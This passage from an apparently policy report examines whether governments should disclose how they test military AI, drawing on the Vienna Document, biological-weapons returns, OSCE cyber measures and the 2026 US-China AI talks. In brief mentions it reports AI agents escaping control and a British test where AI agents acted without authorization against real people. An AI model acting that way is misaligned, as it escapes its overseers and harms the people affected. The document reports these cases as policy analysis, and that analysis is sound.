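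### False reassurance and lower standards

Some critics think publication can make matters worse. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, accuse AI companies and AI safety organizations of borrowing terms such as "red-teaming" and "safety case" from engineering and giving them looser meanings. Militaries can then adopt AI that would fail traditional safety standards while displaying "a veneer of safety". Khlaaf and Myers West also object to who sets the standards, citing Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, who thought that in a democracy technical experts should measure a risk and leave others to decide whether it is acceptable.

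A drone that sees 200 civilian vessels a day in a busy strait could meet the navy's limit of 1 false military label per 1,000 civilian vessels and still mislabel one every five days. If the navy's engineers chose that limit themselves, publishing it might make it look like an agreed standard. Contractors might stop improving the recognizer once it met the limit, and other navies might copy the limit for busier waters.

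But a secret limit would not have been stricter, and fishermen and legislators can do this arithmetic only because the navy published the number. Khlaaf and Myers West object to missing thresholds and to thresholds that technologists choose for everyone else. Both objections are reasons to publish real numbers early enough for people to dispute them. Their criticism applies much more strongly to manuals that promise "rigorous" testing without defining it. This case for publishing depends on critics who can force a change, so it is weaker in a country where the press and legislature can't challenge the navy.

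A rival that wrongly believes a manual might do no harm, and some good, if it only spends longer testing its own drones. It would be in more danger if it let its ferries sail closer to the navy's drones. If a drone attacked a ferry by accident, the rival's officers, having read that drones almost never make such mistakes, could also easily conclude that the navy had ordered the attack.

The navy can reduce these dangers by stating what its limit does not cover. If the published rule applies only in clear weather and the drone hits another country's ferry in fog, that country's government has some reason to think the drone may have hit it by mistake.

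## What similar disclosures achieved in other fields

Governments have published too little about how they test military AI to show whether this information reassures rivals. But states have reported other military practices to one another for decades, including their exercises, biological defense research and cybersecurity policies. Researchers know a fair amount about how often states file these reports, but much less about whether the reports make states feel safer.

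### The Vienna Document

The most demanding of these arrangements is the Vienna Document, in which the members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) promise to describe their armed forces to each other every year. The OSCE has 57 members, including the United States, Russia and almost every country in Europe. They adopted the first Vienna Document in 1990 and the current one in 2011.

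Each state reports the location, personnel and major weapons of its main army and air units, along with its defense plans and budget. It must announce most exercises with 9,000 or more troops at least 42 days ahead, and invite foreign observers if 13,000 or more take part. It must also accept up to three inspections a year by other members, as well as visits to individual units to check the reported data.

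Inspections of this kind began before the Cold War ended. In August 1987, under an earlier agreement, American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk and could count the tanks for themselves.

Governments also learned to work around the rules. For their Zapad exercise in September 2017, Russia and Belarus announced 12,700 troops, 300 below the level that requires observers, but several NATO governments thought the true number was far higher. The rules also don't require advance notice of exercises held without warning to the troops involved, and Russia held many of those.

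In February 2022 Ukraine invoked the Vienna Document to ask Russia why it was massing forces near the border. Russia gave no explanation and stayed away from the meeting that Ukraine then requested. It invaded within two weeks. By 2023 Russia had also stopped sending its annual military data.

The Vienna Document gave Ukraine a recognized way to demand an answer from Russia, though it could hardly have stopped a war that Russia had already decided on. A government with an innocent explanation would have had good reason to give it. Published rules on AI testing give other states no such right to demand answers, so they can infer less from a government's silence about a particular drone.

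### Miotto's plan for military AI

*The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Miotto, 2025) proposes applying the Vienna Document's methods to weapons that contain AI. Miotto, who works at the OSCE's Conflict Prevention Centre, does not expect members to amend the document soon, because the war in Ukraine has destroyed so much trust. The new measures would therefore be voluntary, and states outside the OSCE could copy them.

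Under the plan, states would add AI to the information they already exchange on defense planning. They would estimate their research spending, list the AI-equipped weapons they intended to buy and explain any new doctrine for using them. Other members could ask for clarification, and military chiefs could discuss the answers at the OSCE's existing seminar on doctrine. If a drone's navigation failed and it strayed over a border, its owner would explain the incident through an existing contact point, then record the place, the type of weapon and what had failed in a shared repository.

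States would also demonstrate new AI-equipped weapons to each other. An army might show how an armored vehicle plans a new route around an obstacle, without revealing the algorithm or the training data.

The plan includes almost nothing about how states test these weapons. Miotto thinks governments are unlikely to admit their software's limitations to an adversary, and notes that experts still disagree about how to test military AI. Miotto also argues that when a surveillance drone appears at a border, the neighboring state may care more about why it is there than about whether its software works. If that is generally true, disclosing test practices addresses a fairly minor worry.

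The argument is convincing for an unarmed drone but much less so for one that might misidentify a ferry as a warship. Even with Miotto's stray drone, reliability matters to the neighbor, who has to decide whether to believe the owner's explanation. That would be easier if the owner had already published how it tests navigation and what it does after a failure. The plan also leaves out warships and nuclear command systems, where an AI mistake could do enormous damage, because the Vienna Document doesn't cover them.

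Research on cybersecurity gives some support to Miotto's choice of modest measures. Even unfriendly states seem willing to exchange information about their cyber doctrines and how they organize their forces, but only friendly states are likely to let each other observe exercises.

### Annual returns under the Biological Weapons Convention

Biology is the closest parallel to AI testing, because in both fields the same work can protect people or help harm them. A laboratory that tests a vaccine against anthrax has to keep anthrax, and a red team that learns how to fool a drone has also learned how to attack one.

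The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans germ weapons but has no inspectors. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange annual returns, partly to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". The returns now have six forms, covering laboratories and biodefense programs, outbreaks of disease, scientific publications, laws, past weapons programs and vaccine factories. In the biodefense form, states report a program's aims, funding and contractors, and the staff and laboratory space at each site. They can complete it without giving any research results. A ministry could similarly describe its AI test directorate without releasing a drone's scores.

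Participation in the Biological Weapons Convention's confidence-building measures was poor for a long time. *BWC confidence-building measures* (2024), by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, reports that no more than half of the members submitted returns in any year before 2021. The number of returns passed 100 in 2023 and reached 113 in 2024, according to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025). By September 12, 2025, 108 of the 189 members had submitted returns for that year, according to a United Nations background document (2025) on the convention.

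Training probably explains much of the increase. Daniel Feakes, who heads the convention's support unit, said in a recorded United Nations briefing, *Measures on confidence-building and transparency* (2025), that the unit had run 55 training events since 2022 for people from 145 member states. The number of members that had never sent a return fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 in August 2025.

Far fewer officials read the returns than write them. At a workshop in late 2024, the unit polled about 60 of the national officials who handle them. Twenty-nine percent said they never looked at other countries' returns, 30 percent hardly ever, 34 percent sometimes and 7 percent regularly. Intelligence analysts, who would not have been at the workshop, may read them more closely. Still, if even the specialists seldom read each other's returns, a defense ministry should not assume that officials abroad will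 read its AI testing manual. In the same poll, 77 percent saw value in members discussing the returns together, which would at least give officials a reason to read them.

No one checks the returns, either. The support unit, which has four posts, distributes them but has no mandate to analyze them. Shearer and colleagues interviewed 53 diplomats and independent experts, many of whom worried about errors and omissions. Some errors are innocent, since countries disagree about what counts as biodefense and translate key terms differently. But several interviewees thought that states report only what they want to share and are unlikely to include anything incriminating or that others could not find elsewhere.

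In the worst example, the Soviet Union submitted returns in the system's first years, from 1987 onward, while secretly running the largest germ-weapons program in history. Russia admitted to an offensive program only in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed.

The United States has caused suspicion by leaving germ weapons research out of its returns. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that American agencies had copied a Soviet germ bomblet and built a small germ factory in Nevada to learn what an enemy might do. The government called this work defensive, but other countries learned about it from a newspaper, which made it look much worse than if the government had declared it.

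Most governments also keep their returns from the public. Shearer and colleagues counted 104 returns for 2023, of which only 31 were public. As of August 2025, about 65 percent of that year's returns were restricted. All member states, including the sender's rivals, can read a restricted return. The restriction therefore mainly keeps out scholars and journalists, who might have more time to compare returns and notice gaps than diplomats who also handle other treaties.

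Shearer and colleagues conclude that the returns have not meaningfully increased confidence that members are obeying the convention. That test may be slightly unfair, because Feakes says members never designed the returns for judging compliance. The interviewees were more positive about the effect at home, where officials who have to fill in the forms learn which laboratories their country has, who runs them and where its laws have gaps.

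### Which cyber measures states carry out

The OSCE's members adopted 11 voluntary cybersecurity measures in 2013 and five more in 2016. In *The State of Cyber Confidence-Building Measures*, Pleil (2025) rated 11 of the 16 as widely carried out, though one of these only in part, and four as having limited uptake. Pleil found too little information to rate the remaining one.

The clearest success is a list of contacts. Every OSCE member promised to name an office that others could reach about a cyber incident. About 60 percent had done so by 2015, and all but one have now. OSCE staff test the list twice a year. In the simplest test, they send a message that each contact has to confirm within 24 hours. They report the results to members without naming countries. The Czech Republic also used the list during the COVID-19 pandemic to warn others about attacks on hospitals.

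Some of the other high ratings are weaker evidence of what the measures achieved than they seem. Members promised to consult each other when they suspect one another of an attack. Pleil rates this measure as widely implemented because members have written procedures and practiced them in 2024 and 2025, but no state has yet used it in a real case. Another measure encourages modern laws for cooperation against cybercrime. Nearly all members have such laws, but Pleil notes that they did not pass them to carry out the measure.

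Two of the four measures with limited uptake involve sharing more sensitive information: states' views of current threats and the flaws they find in software. Reporting a flaw is the cyber measure most similar to releasing the results of an AI red team. Governments have been more willing to share their national strategies, and by 2019 the OSCE's internal website held more than 200 documents on how members organize cybersecurity. Use of the website has since declined somewhat.

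The members have also given up on an agreed vocabulary. Serbia led the work on a glossary, which now contains more than 2,000 national terms, but its website says there are no plans to agree on common definitions. States that want to compare AI tests would face the same difficulty with words such as "failure" and "autonomous", though each could still follow Serbia's example and publish its own definitions.

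Other regions are mostly further behind. Pleil finds that the ASEAN Regional Forum, the Asia-Pacific security forum, relies mainly on workshops, which governments can attend without changing any procedures. The Economic Community of West African States adopted three cyber measures in 2024 but had yet to carry them out.

None of these arrangements includes inspections. Pleil explains that anyone can copy malicious software in seconds, that governments have no agreed definition of a cyberweapon, and that an inspector allowed into a state's networks might discover how to attack them. All three problems also apply to military AI.

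### What the arrangements have in common

UN members also report their military spending each year on standard forms, but the number taking part has gone up and down. The United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2026) cites these reports as an example of a measure that struggles because it stands alone. The UN's register of conventional arms has kept its value better, partly because its reporting overlaps with that of the Arms Trade Treaty.

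| Arrangement | What states report | Participation | Who checks | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna Document | Forces, exercises and defense plans | Russia has stopped sending annual data | Other members, through inspections | Exposed some discrepancies, but did not prevent war in 2022 |
| Biological returns | Laboratories, biodefense and related laws | 113 members in 2024 | Nobody formally | Little added confidence, some benefits at home |
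| OSCE cyber measures | Contacts, strategies, threats and software flaws | 56 of 57 members have named a contact | OSCE staff test the contacts | Some use in real incidents |
| UN spending reports | Annual military spending | Fluctuates | No UN audit | Unclear |

All four use standard forms or templates, which make it easier to compare countries and notice missing information. States can still file false reports, however, and only the Vienna Document gives other states the right to check through inspections. Reciprocity is also often weak. For example, a member of the Biological Weapons Convention that never submits a report can still read everyone else's.

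The advisory board also found that a measure attached to a larger agreement tends to weaken when states abandon that agreement. If the Vienna Document exchange had included a page on AI testing, the page would have had an established format and an audience of military specialists, but Russia would have stopped sending it along with everything else.

### Whether disclosure improved relations

States that disclose more may have better relations, but good relations could be the reason they disclose. The Soviet Union accepted foreign inspectors in the late 1980s, when Gorbachev was already trying to end the Cold War, and the first Vienna Document followed the fall of the Berlin Wall. Observers could easily credit the inspections with a calm that came mostly from Gorbachev's other decisions.

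An invented example shows how misleading the comparison can be. Suppose 500 pairs of neighboring states are friendly and 500 are hostile. Among the friendly pairs, 80 percent exchange military reports and 2 percent have a crisis each year. Among the hostile pairs, 20 percent exchange reports and 20 percent have a crisis each year. Within each group, exchanging reports has no effect on the chance of a crisis.

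Of the 500 pairs that exchange reports, 400 are friendly and have 8 crises, and 100 are hostile and have 20. Together they have 28 crises, a rate of 5.6 percent. The 500 pairs that don't exchange reports have 82 crises, a rate of 16.4 percent. Reporting has no effect on the risk of a crisis here, but someone who looked only at those two rates would conclude that it cuts the risk by about two-thirds.

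Mely Caballero-Anthony, a security scholar in Singapore, told the United Nations board that states most need these measures when trust is lowest, which is also when they are least willing to cooperate. American and Russian officials had set up several lines of communication for cyber incidents, but Pleil says this arrangement ended with Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2014, just as the two governments were about to need it more.

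Disclosure sometimes grows while relations get worse. The number of biological returns has risen since 2018, through a pandemic and a major war in Europe. In December 2025, members of the convention could not agree on a program of work or rules of procedure for their annual meeting, according to the United Nations' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025). Germany began sharing more information through the OSCE's cyber contacts in May 2022 because tensions had risen.

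But these examples don't show that reports reassure rivals. Many of the new biological returns come from countries that nobody suspected of making germ weapons, and Germany's warnings may have been most useful to its allies. A better test would take states that began reporting because they happened to receive training, compare them with similar states that did not, and measure whether their neighbors' suspicions changed. Shearer and colleagues recorded what experts thought of the returns, and Pleil recorded what governments did, but neither study measured rivals' fear before and after they read the disclosures.

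A rival may also prefer to stay suspicious. Russia had accused Georgia of hosting dangerous American military research at a laboratory near Tbilisi. When Georgia invited foreign experts to visit the laboratory in November 2018, Russia declined. Russia has since proposed that the biological returns cover military research that states carry out abroad. Several people interviewed by Shearer and colleagues thought the proposal was politically motivated, and one feared that Russia would use the information for propaganda. A navy that publishes how it tests drones has to expect some readers to search the text only for something to accuse it of.

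### Lessons for AI, and their limits

The benefit at home is the most likely to carry over to AI, because it doesn't depend on a rival reading the disclosures. A ministry that had to list every AI system in its weapons, with the office that approved each one, would probably find a few that its testers had never heard of. Some officials in the American audit did not know whether anyone would monitor their system, and they would have had to find out if they'd been required to name the monitoring office on a form.

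Governments could also start small. Japan has encouraged members of the Biological Weapons Convention to begin with a single form and add others in later years, since the first return takes the most work. An AI return could begin with the approving authority, then add documentation standards and rigor criteria. CBW Events notes that shorter forms attract more returns but may contain less information, while longer ones may put governments off. A short AI form that included one number, such as the navy's limit on false military labels, would be more useful than a long one with none.

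The OSCE's contact checks would be simple to copy. A foreign ministry could send a question to the test office named in a published procedure and see whether anyone replied within a day. A reply would not show that the office tests drones well, but repeated silence would suggest that it barely operates. Someone also has to read the states' submissions, and even two or three engineers assigned to compare them and send back questions would improve on the biological system.

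The annual reporting used in older regimes suits AI badly. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention report on each calendar year by April 15 of the next, so other states might not hear about a change made on January 1 for more than 15 months. A navy that updated its AI recognition system every two weeks would make over 30 updates in that time. It would do better to report its rules for updates, including which changes require new trials and who can waive those trials, and to tell other states promptly when the rules change.

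The forms can also become outdated. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention last revised theirs in 2011, and only slightly. Some interviewees told Shearer and colleagues that laboratory space and staff numbers now reveal less, because scientists can do dangerous work on a much smaller scale. An AI form written in 2020 might have covered mainly image recognizers and missed the language models that armed forces began using a few years later. States would need to review such a form every year or two, which is hard when they make decisions by consensus.

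Vienna Document inspections carry over least well to AI, because inspectors can count tanks but can't see how a government tested a drone's software. Reporting thresholds would probably cause the same trouble for AI as they did with Zapad. If governments had to report only drones that select their own targets, they could avoid reporting by keeping an operator nominally in charge.

Private companies make disclosure harder in both biology and AI. The biological forms miss many university and company laboratories, and Feakes said that officials in many countries lack the legal authority to demand the information they need, even from other parts of government. Companies build most of the AI that armed forces use. The UN advisory board wants governments to give these companies incentives to help design confidence-building measures, but a ministry that buys a recognizer can more directly require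 the test records in the contract. It has much less power over the maker of a general-purpose model, which has millions of other customers and can change the model overnight.

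## Exchanges of testing practice between governments

A government can also explain its testing to a rival without publishing anything. Its officials can present the procedures at a meeting and answer questions without leaving copies. The United States and China have discussed such an arrangement for frontier models since May 2026. Larger groups of states have debated testing military AI at summits and at the United Nations, where their commitments are public but vague.

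### Telling one rival or telling everyone

The invented navy could be franker in a closed meeting with the rival's test directorate than on a website. Its engineers might admit that the recognizer had trouble in haze, which they would be unlikely to publish where every other navy could read it. The rival's engineers could ask how often the navy had tested it in haze, and could learn something from a hesitant answer. Track 2 dialogues are often off the record because participants speak more freely that way. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (NCUSCR), a private American organization, held its 15th annual security dialogue with a Chinese foundation, also off the record, in October 2025.

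Governments can also lie more easily in private exchanges. If a government publishes a false claim about 2,995 trials, the sailors who crewed the test boats or the company that lost the drone contract might point out that the trials never happened. In a private exchange, the only people who hear the claim are foreigners who know very little about the trials.

The economists Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons analyzed a version of this problem in 1989. A speaker with two audiences may want to tell them different things. To keep its funding, the navy would like its legislature to think that the drone is nearly ready, but it would like the rival to think that a year of trials remains. It can say both in separate private conversations, but in public it has to choose one. Either lie would then hurt it with one of the audiences, so the rival has more reason to believe what it says. But a second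 audience can also prevent an honest conversation, as it would if the navy's engineers had to discuss the haze in front of reporters.

Delegations can also trade. Suppose two navies meet regularly and each can hand over one test procedure per meeting. A procedure is worth 1 to the navy that receives it and costs the giver 0.6, so each gains 0.4 from a fair swap. A navy that takes a procedure and gives nothing gains 1, but the other side then ends the talks for good. If p is the chance that the talks would otherwise continue after each meeting, fair trading pays when

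0.4 / (1 − p) ≥ 1

which means that p must be at least 0.6. The values are invented, but the dependence on p is general. If both sides expect the next election or spying scandal to end the talks, each will keep its best material at home from the start.

Other countries learn nothing about the trials from such an exchange, even if their ferries cross the same strait and they have as much to fear from the drone as the rival does. The navy's allies might also wonder what else the two sides discussed.

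### The Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

The broadest public promise about testing is in the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023 and revised that November. By the end of 2024, nearly 60 states had endorsed it, but not China or Russia. The declaration is not legally binding, but states that endorse it say they will subject military AI to "appropriate and rigorous testing and assurance" for well-defined uses throughout its life. If a system keeps learning after deployment, they should check that its critical safety features still work.

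These states also promise to make their commitment public and to release appropriate information about how they are carrying it out. The declaration sets no form or deadline for this, so a ministry could comply by posting a paragraph on its website. The word "appropriate" is about as vague as "aspects" in the 2024 white paper. Another clause calls for methods, data sources and documentation that a state's own defense personnel can audit, but it does not give foreigners that access. Most of the endorsers are American allies and partners, which already had little reason to fear careless American testing.

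The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have included China from the start. The organizers did not invite Russia to the first summit, held in The Hague in February 2023, where the United States and China both supported a short call to action. In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 states, including the United States but not China, endorsed a longer Blueprint for Action that encouraged rigorous testing protocols and exchanges of good practice. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states present signed the final document, and neither the United States nor China did. The document's principles included robust testing and sharing information about national oversight where national security allowed.

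So each successive summit produced a more demanding text and lost the support of a major military power. The more demanding texts may have driven some states away, but the change of American government in January 2025 probably explains the last loss better. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defense minister at the time, said in A Coruña that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but were afraid of falling behind their adversaries. Horowitz and Scharre described a similar fear in 2021, and in this case it seems to have discouraged states from promising openness as well as from testing.

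### The United Nations

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in the military domain, asking the secretary-general to collect states' views. Only Russia and North Korea voted against it. A second resolution a year later called for informal exchanges in Geneva during 2026. At such meetings, diplomats can compare testing procedures but do not negotiate commitments.

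A separate forum in Geneva, a group of governmental experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, discusses autonomous weapons. In 2019 the group agreed on 11 guiding principles, one of which makes risk assessment part of the design, testing and deployment of any weapon. Its current mandate ends in 2026. Neither Geneva forum has required any state to publish its testing practices.

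The three largest military powers want different things from these meetings. The United States now prefers to deal with China directly, and in late 2025 it voted with Russia and a handful of other states against a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons. China wants the United Nations to play the central role in governing AI, but its papers to the organization contain almost nothing about how it tests weapons. Russia argues that existing international law is sufficient and that the expert group is the right place for any discussion. Ioana Puscas (2024) notes in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence: A Multilateral Perspective*, a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), that a 2022 Russian working paper mentions confidence-building measures (CBMs), but only their general role in collective security.

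Many smaller states want a binding treaty on autonomous weapons and insist that voluntary measures must not replace it. Britain told the expert group in 2023 that a treaty could not serve the purpose of confidence-building measures (CBMs), and that states would need CBMs even if they agreed on a treaty.

### What delegates told UNIDIR

In late May 2024 UNIDIR asked national delegates from all of the UN's regional groups which measures they would accept. The delegates spoke on condition that nobody would attribute their remarks. UNIDIR gave them ten proposed measures with 16 ways of carrying them out, and they scored each option from 1 to 4 for political acceptability and for expected impact. The table gives the average scores for half of the options.

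| Option | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Commit publicly to writing a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Publish best practices and lessons from T&E | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Track 2 exchanges between scientists | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Regular military talks on scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Agree on principles for the riskiest uses | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Publish how legal weapons reviews work | 3.0 | 3.3 |
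| Create a new international forum on AI safety | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Create a UN expert group on CBMs for AI | 2.5 | 2.7 |

Publishing testing practices tied for third place on acceptability but only for tenth on impact. The delegates seem to have thought that states could easily accept it and that it would do moderate good. Military talks scored almost as well on acceptability and better on impact. This gives some support to private exchanges, although the delegates were scoring talks about doctrine and escalation rather than test procedures.

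The differences in scores are small enough to need caution. If nine of 30 delegates each gave one more point, the average would rise from 3.2 to 3.5. Puscas warns that the results illustrate one consultation and do not represent the whole UN membership. Because the scores are anonymous averages, they do not show how any major military power voted, and a state with no military AI can approve of publishing test practices without giving anything up.

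The option also required little of states, which would publish voluntarily and choose which lessons to share. The list did not mention rigor criteria or test results. Support can fall when a measure comes closer to a state's own decisions, as it did with legal weapons reviews. Delegates rated the acceptability of publishing even high-level information about their review process at 3.0, compared with 3.3 for funding and training reviewers. Puscas thinks states may be more willing to help each other conduct reviews than to reveal how they conduct their own.

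The delegates agreed that governments should keep discussing confidence-building measures without waiting for regulation. Some worried that AI had no agreed definition, but others pointed out that states had developed such measures for outer space without defining a space weapon. Several wanted more training for countries that do not develop AI, partly because some voluntary measures may later become binding.

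Participants' main reservation was about creating new institutions. Small delegations cannot send people to every meeting, and one participant warned against "the proliferation of non-proliferation discussions". They also disagreed about the right level for talks. Regional measures have worked well in cybersecurity, but some delegates feared that small groups would settle on local standards that nobody could later combine. A bilateral agreement between the United States and China could cause the same problem on a larger scale, since other countries might have to accept the two governments' definitions of a serious AI incident.

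### From Geneva to the White House

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions. Neither government published anything about testing afterward, and they did not hold a second round under President Biden. In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

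When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the United States and China would set up a protocol on best practices for AI. He said the United States could hold such talks because it was "in the lead". Presumably he meant that it could negotiate from strength, but the country in the lead also has more to give away when the two exchange technical practices.

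In September, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York for trade negotiations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called their exchanges on AI candid, in-depth and constructive. According to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026), the two sides wanted a formal channel, including an emergency hotline, and a shared understanding of major risks such as AI agents that escape control. Bessent said it was important to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers.

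Trump and Xi approved the plan at the White House later that month. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the two governments' statements, which are nearly identical. Both announce a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House said the next exchange would be "by November 2026", while China said "in November 2026". The White House also used "super intelligence" (SI), Trump's preferred name for AI, where China used "AI".

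The different names may be harmless, since Trump uses the new one for AI in general. But most engineers use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, and a Chinese official could reasonably ask whether an "SI incident" includes an accident with an ordinary chatbot. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the governments had not explained which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what they would tell each other. For example, it is unclear whether either government would have to report an incident like the British institute's test in which AI agents acted without authorization against real people.

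The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). After an accident with the patrol drone, officers would more naturally use a military line than one Treasury officials negotiated for frontier models.

Chinese commentators had specific ideas for November. The best informed was probably 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), in *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a social-media account linked to China's state broadcaster. A person close to the Chinese negotiators told the account that time had been very short in September and that the two sides planned to take up specific problems at the next meeting. It suggested three tasks:

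- agree on how to classify and grade AI risks, including which behavior counts as a serious loss of control;
- settle which incidents each side must report, how fast, with what information, and what happens if it does not;
- bring AI into wider exchanges in which China participates fully and more countries have a say.

None of the three is an exchange of testing methods, although the first comes close. If the governments graded risks together, each would have to reveal what it considers dangerous, which neither has done fully for frontier models. The proposal to penalize failures to report would go well beyond a voluntary CBM.

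### Bessent's offer

Bessent described the American plan in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations on November 10. The Treasury released the prepared text the same day, as Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) reports. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". They would also exchange practices for keeping human judgment in command and alert each other to serious incidents.

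This is the most explicit public statement by either government that the two will share testing practices, but it is still an expectation. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) noted that Bessent gave no start date for the alert channel and did not explain how officials would handle a warning. He also did not say which tests the two sides would discuss or whether anyone outside the talks would see the results.

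The Chinese state news agency Xinhua covered the same dinner. Its article, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), quoted Bessent's hope that the dialogue would prevent misunderstandings but left out the offer to exchange testing practices. The omission may mean nothing, since the article was short and covered several speakers, but readers who relied on it would not have learned of the offer.

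China and the United States could probably help each other. China's government publishes pass marks for chatbots but little about testing for dangerous abilities. The American government publishes hacking tests but has classified its process for setting a danger threshold. An exchange might begin with China explaining how it would test for dangerous abilities and the United States explaining where its threshold lies.

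Such an exchange would cover only part of what worries rivals, though. Bessent spoke about advanced models "before their release", and a navy does not release its recognizer. The patrol drone would almost certainly fall outside the exchange, even if its engineers used a frontier model to help write the software.

### What happened in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on November 19 in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of an Asia-Pacific economic summit. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reported that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for cooperation on safety and for keeping AI under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, without explaining what these were. It also reported that they had discussed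 superintelligence, without defining it. BigGo Finance is a news aggregator, and the better-sourced accounts of the summit do not mention such guardrails.

The clearest result concerned military AI. The day after the summit, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview he described it more narrowly, as an agreement ruling out a "major military operation" without human involvement.

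A version of the patrol drone that chooses its own targets would break the agreement if humans must take part in every military decision. It would probably comply if the rule covers only major operations, because an attack on one boat is hardly a major operation. The United States presumably intends the narrower meaning, since its own directive allows such weapons after senior review. Under either reading, the agreement does not specify how to establish that a human was really involved. An operator who approves 200 recommendations an hour has 18 seconds for each, and only a test of operators and software together would show whether that is long enough.

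There is no public record of a separate session of the AI dialogue in November. Officials may have held one in Shenzhen without announcing it, or they may count the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Gilad Abiri, 2026), published in the Chinese magazine Caixin five days after the summit, discusses what the talks should cover next. A photo caption in the article still describes the next round as scheduled for November. By early December neither government had published a protocol or any testing practice it had received from the other. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce.

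### Arguments about the talks

In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) argues for judging the dialogue as a confidence-building measure, not as arms control. The talks would not slow either country's AI research or change the balance of power between them, and they have no means of enforcement or verification. Lonergan thinks they might still reduce tension by making each country less opaque to the other. On this view, the talks could succeed even if both countries kept building the same systems, provided they became less likely to misread an accident.

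Lonergan also points out that China considers AI a risk to the security of its regime and ruling party as well as to international stability. This could complicate an exchange on testing. If a Chinese regulator says that a model failed its safety assessment, the regulator may mean that the model criticized the Communist Party, and an American tester could learn about Chinese censorship but not about loss of control. However, both governments worry about AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons, so "safety" means roughly the same thing to them on at least that subject.

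The talks could also give each government intelligence about the other. An American tester would learn from the Chinese delegation's questions which dangers Chinese officials take seriously and how much they understand about evaluating agents. The choice of delegates would also be informative, because a ministry that sends only diplomats to a meeting about testing may have no testers. This is one reason a government might welcome talks with a rival it does not trust, but it also gives both delegations a reason to say as little as possible. Chinese officials who suspected an intelligence operation would probably send people who knew nothing of interest.

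Skeptics in Washington expect China to gain more, because evaluation methods can also help companies improve their models. They can point to the September accusation that Chinese companies had copied American ones. Bessent himself said after Shenzhen that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks, and that the best defense was for American laboratories to keep their lead. The skeptics' argument is strongest against sharing test tasks and methods for improving a model's score, and much weaker against comparing thresholds, which reveal little about method.

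Chinese state media mostly welcomed the talks but connected them to complaints about American policy. China Economic Net's *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026) expressed hope that sharing experience and assessing risks together would reduce misjudgments, which is similar to the American argument for disclosing test practices. It also criticized technology and trade barriers between the two countries. The United States tightened its controls on advanced AI chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, which gave Chinese officials a new reason to doubt that Washington wanted cooperation.

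Abiri argued that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system, the subject closest to Bessent's offer. Unlike a private exchange between officials, agreed duties would give other countries and independent researchers a standard against which to compare a company's conduct.

They would also be closer to the regulation opposed by Trump, who had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. But his objection to global rules does not rule out telling China how the United States tests, because a government can describe its own practice without accepting any limit on it. Xi's support for international cooperation is similarly weak evidence of openness. China did not join the last two REAIM documents, and Xi could give the same speech whether or not the People's Liberation Army tested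 its weapons well.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants to bring more countries into the discussion. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI, which Britain would pursue during its 2027 G20 presidency. According to the Prime Minister's Office, the compact would cover independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents.

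The combination is unusual. Under the Political Declaration, states are asked to release information, but nobody is responsible for checking it, and the Chinese and American governments have so far discussed sharing information without outside confirmation. If independent experts could confirm that a government had followed its testing rules, a rival would not have to rely on that government's word alone. Burnham has not yet explained who would do the checking, whether they would examine companies or governments, or whether the compact would apply to armed forces.

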